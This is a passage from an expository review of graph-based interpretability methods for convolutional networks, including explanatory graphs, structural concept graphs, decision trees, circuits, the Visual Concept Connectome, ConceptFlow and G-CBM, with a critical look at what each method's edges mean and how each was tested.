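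Fast R-CNN, an object detector, did poorly on birds, but three examples are very few for retraining a large network. The results therefore support using the graph when labels are scarce and don't show how it would compare if hundreds of labelled heads were available.

Some animals were exceptions to the averages. For cows in the Pascal dataset, the graph's distance was 0.258, while selected CNN units reached 0.220 and four other methods also did better than the graph. The difficulty seems to come from Pascal's photographs, which may show cows in more awkward poses or with their heads hidden more often, because the graph was the best of the compared methods for cattle in the ImageNet photographs, at 0.185. In the ImageNet test, at least one competing method beat the graph on six of the 30 animals: turtles, dogs, zebras, swine, hippos and elephants.

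*Explanatory Graphs for CNNs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2018), an extended paper, also used a stricter test that counted a head as found only if the predicted and true boxes had an IoU of at least 0.5. The graph found 20.3 per cent of heads in the Pascal photographs, and Fast R-CNN found 15.5 per cent. In the ImageNet photographs, the figures were 39.1 and 31.9 per cent. The graph led clearly for birds, cats and dogs, but other methods did better for cows, horses and sheep. For cows, the graph found 8.2 per cent of heads and Fast R-CNN found 18.7 per cent.

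These figures are low partly because the And-Or graph predicts the centre of a part and does not properly model its size. A prediction in the right place can still fail because the box is too large or too small. Zhang and colleagues mention this as a reason why detectors sometimes did better. Both tests assume that the head is somewhere in the picture, so they don't measure how often the program would find a head where there is none.

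### What the graph still needs from people

Zhang and colleagues call learning the explanatory graph unsupervised because it requires no outlines of heads, legs or tails. But people still have to draw a box around each animal and say which animal it is. The boxes matter because the top layer of patterns relies on the animals being in similar positions after cropping. Naming the patterns also requires three marked examples per part, which is far less work than outlining the thousands of parts in Broden.

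In the main experiments, Zhang and colleagues also took a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet and, before explaining it, fine-tuned it to tell a single kind of animal from background images. The units in such a network are unlikely to respond to anything but that animal and its surroundings. A unit in the original classifier might fire on both car wheels and cow legs, which don't share a stable layout.

*Extracting an Explanatory Graph to Interpret a CNN* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2020), the journal version of this work, includes a VGG-16 trained to separate six kinds of animal from the other 14 Pascal categories. The graph's patterns usually stood for parts that several of the animals share. This result is encouraging, but the evidence consists of example patches, and the six animals were birds and five four-legged mammals with broadly similar bodies. It doesn't show that the method could split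 a unit that responds to both animals and vehicles.

The user also sets the number of patterns per unit in advance, so the program can't find that one unit responds to two parts and another to six. Both get 20 or 40 patterns, or ten in the last layer of the ResNets, where a map has only 49 positions. Several of a unit's patterns may mark the same part in different poses or at slightly different places, so the number of patterns is not a count of the parts the unit detects.

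In the journal version, neither 15 nor 25 edges per pattern was clearly better. Graphs with 15 edges usually did better when the team judged localisation by IoU, while those with 25 gave smaller distances to the true part. The team also plotted the probabilities along the edges of one graph and found that they broadly agreed with the assumed Gaussian.

The method handles textures less well than parts. A unit that responds to fur may fire all over a dog, with no fixed position relative to its ears or legs, so the model tends to assign those activations to noise. The 2018 extension says that separating textures from a unit's other responses is still difficult, and calls the graph a rough representation of the network. The journal version adds that a graph of parts could hardly recognise objects better than the CNN, since the CNN also uses the textures the graph leaves out.

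### What an edge records

An edge between a muzzle pattern and a head pattern means the two appeared together in many images and kept a similar arrangement. It doesn't mean the muzzle unit helps activate the head unit. The learning procedure uses the activation maps of both layers but not the weights that connect them. It also works from the top down, whereas the network calculates each layer from the one below.

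A horse's muzzle is attached to its head, so the muzzle and head patterns would keep a stable arrangement even if the network detected them independently. The program could therefore draw the same edge between them even if the weight between the two units were zero. Testing whether the muzzle response contributes to the head response would require switching off the first and seeing whether the second became weaker. The experiments with explanatory graphs test where patterns fall, and none of them does this.

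The graph doesn't show which parts matter for the classification. The 2018 extension compares the graph's maps of pattern locations with Grad-CAM maps, which use gradients to highlight the regions that most affect a class score. Grad-CAM concentrated on the most distinctive parts of an animal, while the graph's patterns were spread fairly evenly over its body. A pattern on a horse's flank, for example, can be stable but have almost no effect on whether the network classifies the image as a horse.

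The journal version tries a different way of locating a pattern. It multiplies each activation by the gradient of the class score to estimate how much that activation contributes to the prediction, then chooses the position where the product has the largest magnitude. This uses some information about the network's output, but the edges still come from how the activations are arranged in the training images.

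## Later graph explanations and what their edges mean

The edges of an explanatory graph represent only the arrangement of part patterns. Researchers have since built several other graphs of visual concepts. These graphs look similar, with small pictures joined by lines, but an edge may represent a spatial relation, an amount added to a class score, a weight inside the network or a correlation.

### Where the parts lie

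Ge, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *A Peek Into the Reasoning of Neural Networks*, introduced structural concept graphs, whose edges record where concepts lie in a picture. To find the concepts for a class such as "fire engine", they cut photographs of fire engines into segments, ran the segments through the classifier and grouped those that produced similar activations. They then ranked the groups with TCAV and kept the top few. When they used only 50 photographs of ambulances, the top groups mostly showed background, so they added a first step that masks irrelevant regions with Grad-CAM.

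Each node is the average activation vector for one group, so it is a direction across a layer's units, not a single unit. The program numbers the nodes, and people name them by looking at the segments. In one example, the four nodes for "fire engine" correspond to an engine grille, a bumper, a wheel and a ladder.

For each new image, the program looks for segments that match the concepts of each class and builds one graph per class. Every pair of nodes has an edge in each direction. Each edge holds the image coordinates of both concepts, $p_{ji}$, and a learned weight, $e_{ji}$, for how much concept $i$ depends on concept $j$.

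A second network then learns to imitate the classifier, with these graphs as its input. In each layer, a node combines its own features $f_i$ with those of the other nodes:

$$f_i^{\text{new}}=W_1f_i+\sum_{j\ne i}W_3\,[\,e_{ji}W_2f_j,\ p_{ji}\,]$$

The square brackets join two lists into one, and the matrices $W_1$, $W_2$ and $W_3$ are learned. The weights $e_{ji}$ differ from class to class. A final step turns the graphs for all the classes into class probabilities, which are trained to match the original classifier's. Ge and colleagues also masked one concept at random in the training images, so that the second network would learn to reproduce the classifier's response to missing parts.

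They answer "why a fire engine?" by multiplying the second network's values for each node and edge by the gradient of the fire-engine score. Positive results count for the class and negative results against it. They answer "why not an ambulance?" by doing the same with the ambulance graph for the same picture. That graph's nodes often score negatively because nothing in the picture looks much like an ambulance's parts.

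The main test used 119 photographs that Xception, a CNN trained on ImageNet, had misclassified. The researchers replaced the segments that scored badly for the correct class with better-scoring ones from other pictures of that class. Xception then misclassified only 5 of the 119. It still misclassified 117 when they used random patches as replacements, and 115 when they replaced segments that already scored well. This is good evidence that the scores identify regions that matter to Xception, not just to the model trained to imitate it. But the replacements changed what the parts looked like, so they mostly tested the nodes rather than the edges.

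To test the edges, Ge and colleagues moved the wheels of a fire engine into the sky. The contributions of the wheels' three edges fell from between 0.49 and 0.62 to between −0.34 and −0.10, but the probability of "fire engine" fell only from 0.76 to 0.71. The change in the edges was expected because coordinates are part of their input, but the arrangement seems to have had little effect on the prediction.

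The edges mattered more in a test with toy vehicles. The researchers trained a ResNet-18 on buses, military vehicles and tanks, each class photographed in a single pose, and tested it on all three poses. In most of the errors, the parts supported the correct class but the edges counted against it. Adding 450 pictures of military vehicles in all three poses raised average accuracy from 50 to 60 per cent, while adding 450 in the original pose made no difference. The diagnosis from the graph was correct, but the researchers had introduced the fault themselves, and more varied poses would have helped whatever the graph showed.

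The edges still describe how the second network works. Two networks can reach the same answers through different computations, and Xception has no component that receives the coordinates of a wheel and a ladder. The networks' agreement on masked and altered pictures makes the imitation more credible, but it doesn't show that Xception compares positions in the same way.

### How much each part adds

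Another kind of link connects a part to the class score. *Interpreting CNNs via Decision Trees* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2019) calculates how much each unit adds to a prediction. It changes the CNN so that each unit in the top convolutional layer has only one meaning, whereas the earlier work on explanatory graphs, also led by Zhang, splits a unit into several patterns.

The researchers add a new convolutional layer and train the network with an extra penalty, the filter loss. The penalty favours units that fire at one place when a part is present and not at all when it is absent. The training needs no part labels, but people name the units afterwards, by hand or by matching each one to the nearest marked part. The penalty doesn't work with the skip connections in a ResNet, so the experiments used AlexNet and three VGG networks.

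For any one image, the layers above these units act as a weighted sum. With one activation $x_d$ for each unit, the class score is approximately

$$y\approx\sum_d g_d\,x_d+b$$

where $g_d$ is the gradient of the score with respect to that unit and $b$ is a constant. The product $g_dx_d$ is the unit's contribution. Here is a made-up example for a bird:

| Part | Activation | Gradient | Contribution | Share |
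|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 71% |
| Torso | 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 21% |
| Tail | 2 | −0.1 | −0.2 | 7% |

The shares ignore the sign, so the tail gets 7 per cent although it counts against "bird".

The decision tree summarises the gradients of individual images. At first every training image of the class is a separate leaf. The program repeatedly merges two groups with similar gradients, such as pictures of standing birds, and keeps only the units that matter to the merged group. The branches therefore join a general group of images to more specific ones, rather than one part to another. A branch below "standing birds" doesn't mean that the network first determines whether the bird is standing.

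Zhang and colleagues checked the contributions by ablation. They removed the units for one part and compared the fall in the class score with the tree's estimate. For birds, the average error at the top of the tree was 1.3 per cent of the class score, but the formula as printed averages signed errors, so overestimates could cancel underestimates. Agreement was weaker when the contributions were compared unit by unit. In VGG-16, the contributions from the most general groups matched those for the individual image with an overlap of only 0.21 to 0.23, where 1 is perfect. The leaves scored 1, but only because they start as exact copies of each image's gradients.

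The tree also loses some accuracy. On one set of 30 kinds of animal, the modified VGG-16 told the chosen animal from other images 96.7 per cent of the time. The tree's four or five most general groups were right 94.4 per cent of the time, and its leaves 87.8 per cent. The leaves do worse because each describes a single image of the class and ignores everything else. Zhang and colleagues call the tree an approximate explanation, partly because the penalty doesn't always stop a unit from firing on unrelated things. The tree also explains the modified CNN, which may use different object parts from the original.

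### Weights inside the network

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) take their edges directly from the trained network, so they don't need a second network to imitate it. They define a circuit as a small piece of the network made up of features and the weights between them. They treat its nodes as directions in a layer, though they usually study single units. Its edges are the weights $w_k(c,u,v)$ that the convolution uses to calculate the later unit $k$ from the earlier unit $c$.

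An edge between two units is a small grid of numbers, because a filter has a separate weight for each relative position. In a middle layer of GoogLeNet (which Olah and colleagues call InceptionV1), a unit for cars has positive weights for windows in the upper part of its filter and for wheels in the lower part. If the wheel unit has an activation of 3 one cell below the centre and the weight there is 2, it adds 6 to the car unit's total. If the same activation were one cell above the centre, where the weight might be −1, it would subtract 3.

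Olah and colleagues found a more elaborate circuit for dogs. Over three layers, one set of units detects heads facing left and another detects heads facing right, with negative weights between the two sets. A later unit has positive weights from both and so responds to heads facing either way. The network could have mixed eyes, fur and snouts together regardless of position, and the researchers were surprised that training had produced something so orderly.

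The best-tested circuit is a simple one that detects curves. A curve detector has positive weights from earlier curve detectors, arranged along the curve, and negative weights from detectors of the opposite orientation. Olah and colleagues used this pattern to set a curve detector's weights by hand, and the result behaved much like the trained detector. Few explanations in this field have passed a comparable test. Olah and colleagues left the equivalent test for the dog circuit, editing its weights, to later work.

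A weight alone doesn't show how much one unit affects another on a given image, because the effect also depends on the earlier unit's activation. A unit that never fires near cars adds nothing to the car unit's response to a car, even if the weight between them is large. GoogLeNet often uses two filters in a row, and the published edges are the product of the two, without the step between them that sets negative values to zero.

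The labels matter as much here as in network dissection. *Visualizing Weights*, a follow-up from 2021, compares a network's weights to the instructions of a compiled program, and in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah compares the units to variables whose names someone has to work out first. If the "wheel" unit actually responded to any dark circle, the weight would stay the same but the explanation of how the network detects cars would be wrong. Polysemantic units make weights harder to interpret. If two connected units each have five meanings, the weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

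GoogLeNet seems to create some of these units from units that detect only one thing. After the layer with the car unit, it spreads the information about cars over several units that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues see this as an example of superposition.

### Sensitivity between concepts

If a network represents cars across many units, a graph with one node per unit will not show them clearly. In *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024) make each node a direction in activation space. They object that an earlier graph of units and object parts ignores superposition and lacks meaningful edge weights. Explanatory graphs let a unit have several meanings, so the first objection is too strong for them, but they can't represent a concept that needs several units at once.

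A connectome describes one class and is built from 50 pictures of it. At the highest chosen layer, the program divides each picture into regions with similar activations. It then subdivides each region using the activations of the next layer down. The program runs each region back through the network with the rest of the picture blacked out, so that the surroundings can't affect the result. It groups similar regions across the pictures, and the centre of each group becomes a node. The method uses no list of concepts, and people interpret a node from its example regions.

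The edges extend TCAV, which measures how a concept affects a class score, to pairs of concepts in different layers. A linear classifier finds the direction $v$ of the earlier concept. For each region $x$ that belongs to the later concept, the program asks whether a small step along $v$ would bring the later layer's activations closer to that concept's centre $q$:

$$S(x)=-\nabla_a\lVert F(a)-q\rVert\cdot v$$

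Here $a$ is the earlier layer's activation and $F$ is the part of the network between the two layers. The minus sign makes $S$ positive when the distance shrinks. The printed formula omits this sign, but the paper's explanation requires it. The edge weight is the share of regions with a positive $S$. If a step towards "wheel" brings 40 of 50 regions closer to "wheel on the road", the edge weight is 0.8. Like a TCAV score, the edge weight doesn't measure the size of the effect.

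In a connectome for "tow truck" in VGG-16, wheels and patches of asphalt both feed into "wheel on the road". The last layer has one concept for tow trucks and another for roads, trees and the car being towed, and both strongly affect the prediction. Other classes showed a similar pattern. In connectomes covering every layer of three networks, the number of concepts peaked at about 20 around a third of the way through the network and fell to about two at the end, usually one for the object and one for its background. Computing a connectome takes 36 hours with every layer and 15 minutes with four.

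Kowal and colleagues ran two tests on the finished graph. In the first, they subtracted a randomly chosen concept's direction from the activations at each of four layers. Accuracy on the class fell faster than when they subtracted random directions. But random directions are a fairly easy comparison, because they need not resemble any activation the network produces. Subtracting directions for concepts from other classes would have been a stricter test.

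The second test concerned the edges. For each concept, it compared the average of the edge weights along every path to the class with the sum of the class scores of that concept's regions. The two were positively correlated in VGG-16 and in a vision transformer. However, because the class scores were summed instead of averaged, concepts with more regions could score higher for that reason alone. Both tests measure effects on the class. To test the edge from "wheel" to "wheel on the road", one would suppress the first concept and see whether the second became weaker.

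The researchers also used connectomes to examine why a ResNet-50 had called a tricycle a rickshaw. The wheel and handlebars matched concepts for "tricycle", but the background and a folding hood matched concepts for "rickshaw" from the second of four layers onwards. They suggest that the hood may have caused the mistake, which they could easily have checked by editing the hood out of the picture.

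### Concepts that rise and fall together

*ConceptFlow* (Mu, Dou and colleagues, 2025) returns to single units but lets each one have many concepts. A node is a unit paired with one concept from a fixed list that people wrote and annotated. The list for handwritten digits has 21 concepts on three levels, from strokes through shapes such as corners to whole digits. The list for animals has 49 concepts on four levels.

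To find out which concepts go with a unit, the program first makes a picture of the patterns that the unit has learned and lays it over the input image. The network then processes the combined picture, and an added attention module gives every concept a relevance score. The researchers repeat this for many images. Write $b_i$ for the scores of concept $i$ with a unit in one layer, and $b_j$ for the scores of concept $j$ with a unit in the next. The strength of the edge between them is

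$$P_{ij}=|\rho(b_i,b_j)|$$

where $\rho$ is the Spearman correlation, which compares how the two lists rank the images. The program then divides each row of these values by its total. If "corner" has correlations of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2 with three later concepts, the results are 0.50, 0.375 and 0.125.

Mu and colleagues interpret these numbers as the probability that one concept turns into another, but a correlation can't show that. Sevens have corners, so the scores for "corner" and "seven" would rise together across images even if neither unit affected the other. Taking the absolute value also turns a strong negative correlation into a strong edge. They found that most pathways ran in both directions between low-level and high-level concepts, and took this as a sign of two-way communication. But a CNN like theirs passes information only from earlier layers to later ones, so a "backward" flow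 just means that a high-level concept in one layer correlates with a simpler one in the next.

The pruning test gives the edges more support. Mu and colleagues took a three-layer CNN that separates odd from even digits and deleted the weights between pairs of units that their graph connects. Accuracy fell to chance, about 50 per cent, after they had removed roughly 30 per cent of the connections. When they instead deleted weights between pairs that the graph does not connect, accuracy was still around 60 per cent after they had removed nearly 95 per cent. The graph evidently identifies connections that this small network depends on, but this may be because the units involved are the most active ones.

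The results were less clear for a five-layer CNN that separates carnivores from herbivores. Removing the graph's connections did not cause the steepest fall in accuracy, but it eventually lowered accuracy to 40 per cent, while the other kinds of pruning lowered it only to about 60. Mu and colleagues consider 40 per cent worse than guessing, and therefore a sign that they had disrupted the network's reasoning. But the test images were split 60 to 40 between the two classes, so a broken network that gave the same answer for every image would score either 60 or 40 per cent, depending on the answer.

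### A graph that makes the prediction

*Beyond Heatmaps* (Hossain, Amirli and colleagues, July 2026) proposed a classifier called G-CBM that predicts from a concept graph. It keeps the convolutional layers of a trained network unchanged and replaces the layers that turn their output into a class. Its explanations therefore apply to the new classifier's predictions, not the original network's.

G-CBM cuts each image into overlapping 70 by 70 pixel patches and runs them through the frozen layers. Non-negative matrix factorisation then finds 6 to 16 directions, called concepts, that can be added in different amounts to approximate every patch's activations. Nobody labels the concepts in advance, and names such as "lesion-boundary-like" come from looking at the patches where each concept is strongest.

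For a new image, each node averages the patches' activations, weighted by how strongly each patch shows the concept, and ignores weak matches. A graph attention network then updates every node using all the nodes:

$$h_v^{\text{new}}=\sum_u \alpha_{vu}\,W h_u$$

The edge weight $\alpha_{vu}$ sets how much node $u$ contributes to the update of node $v$, and the weights for each $v$ add up to 1. The weights depend on the image but contain no positions. The program averages the updated nodes and calculates the class from that average.

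Hossain and colleagues tested it on three sets of skin photographs, where the task is to tell melanomas from harmless moles, and on two ImageNet classes, ambulances and recreational vehicles. The table gives the AUC for telling the two classes apart.

| Images | ResNet-50: original; graph | DenseNet-201: original; graph | MobileNet-V2: original; graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAM10000 (skin) | 0.891; 0.923 | 0.901; 0.907 | 0.912; 0.892 |
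| PH2 (skin) | 0.903; 0.960 | 0.945; 0.937 | 0.943; 0.913 |
| Derm7pt (skin) | 0.828; 0.868 | 0.850; 0.834 | 0.901; 0.830 |
| ImageNet, two classes | 0.980; 0.983 | 0.973; 0.985 | 0.980; 0.956 |

The paper highlights an average gain of 3.7 per cent over ResNet-50. With MobileNet-V2, the graph did worse on all four sets, by an average of 3.9 per cent, and with DenseNet-201 it made almost no difference overall. An ordinary MobileNet-V2 did as well on average as the best graph model. The conclusion that concept graphs needn't reduce accuracy therefore holds for only some networks. The PH2 result is especially uncertain, because only about 30 of that set's 200 images were used for testing.

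The graph model can show where a concept appears by drawing boxes around its strongest patches. In one example, the top concept for an ambulance falls on its chevron markings. The evidence for this grounding is three correctly classified images. Hossain and colleagues did not compare the boxes with regions that people had outlined.

They did test the importance scores by deleting nodes in order of importance and tracking the prediction. The area under the resulting curve was 10 to 16 points lower than with random deletion, so the ranking reflects what the new classifier uses. But the score is the size of a gradient without its sign, so a concept that counts against melanoma can rank as high as one that counts for it.

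Replacing the graph attention network with a linear classifier or a simple neural network lowered the AUC on every dataset, which suggests that combining the concepts with graph attention helps. But nobody tested the edges separately, so this result doesn't show that a particular edge reflects a real relation, such as one between the border of a mole and its colour.

### Comparing the edges

Suppose each of these methods found a muzzle and a head in a picture of a horse. Moving the muzzle should affect a structural concept graph or a circuit, but a connectome's edge does not encode position. If a circuit or connectome is right, switching off the muzzle detector should weaken the head detector. ConceptFlow's edge is a correlation, which could hold even if the head detector did not weaken. The decision tree links each part to "horse" but does not link the parts to each other.

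| Method | What a node is | Where names come from | What an edge or link means | What ties it to the original network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanatory graph | part of a unit's responses | a few marked parts | steady relative position | patterns stay on the same part |
| Structural concept graph | direction | people look at segments | positions and a learned dependence | imitation; replacing segments |
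| Decision tree | group of images; its links start from single units | people match units to parts | amount added to the class score | ablation, on a modified CNN |
| Circuit | unit or direction | people study each unit | weight at each relative position | uses its weights; handmade curve detector |
| Visual Concept Connectome | direction | people look at regions | how often one concept moves activations towards another | suppressing concepts; path strength against class scores |
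| ConceptFlow | unit paired with a concept | annotated list | correlation across images | deleting weights in small CNNs |
| G-CBM | direction | people look at patches | attention between concepts | shares its frozen layers; deletion tests only the new classifier |
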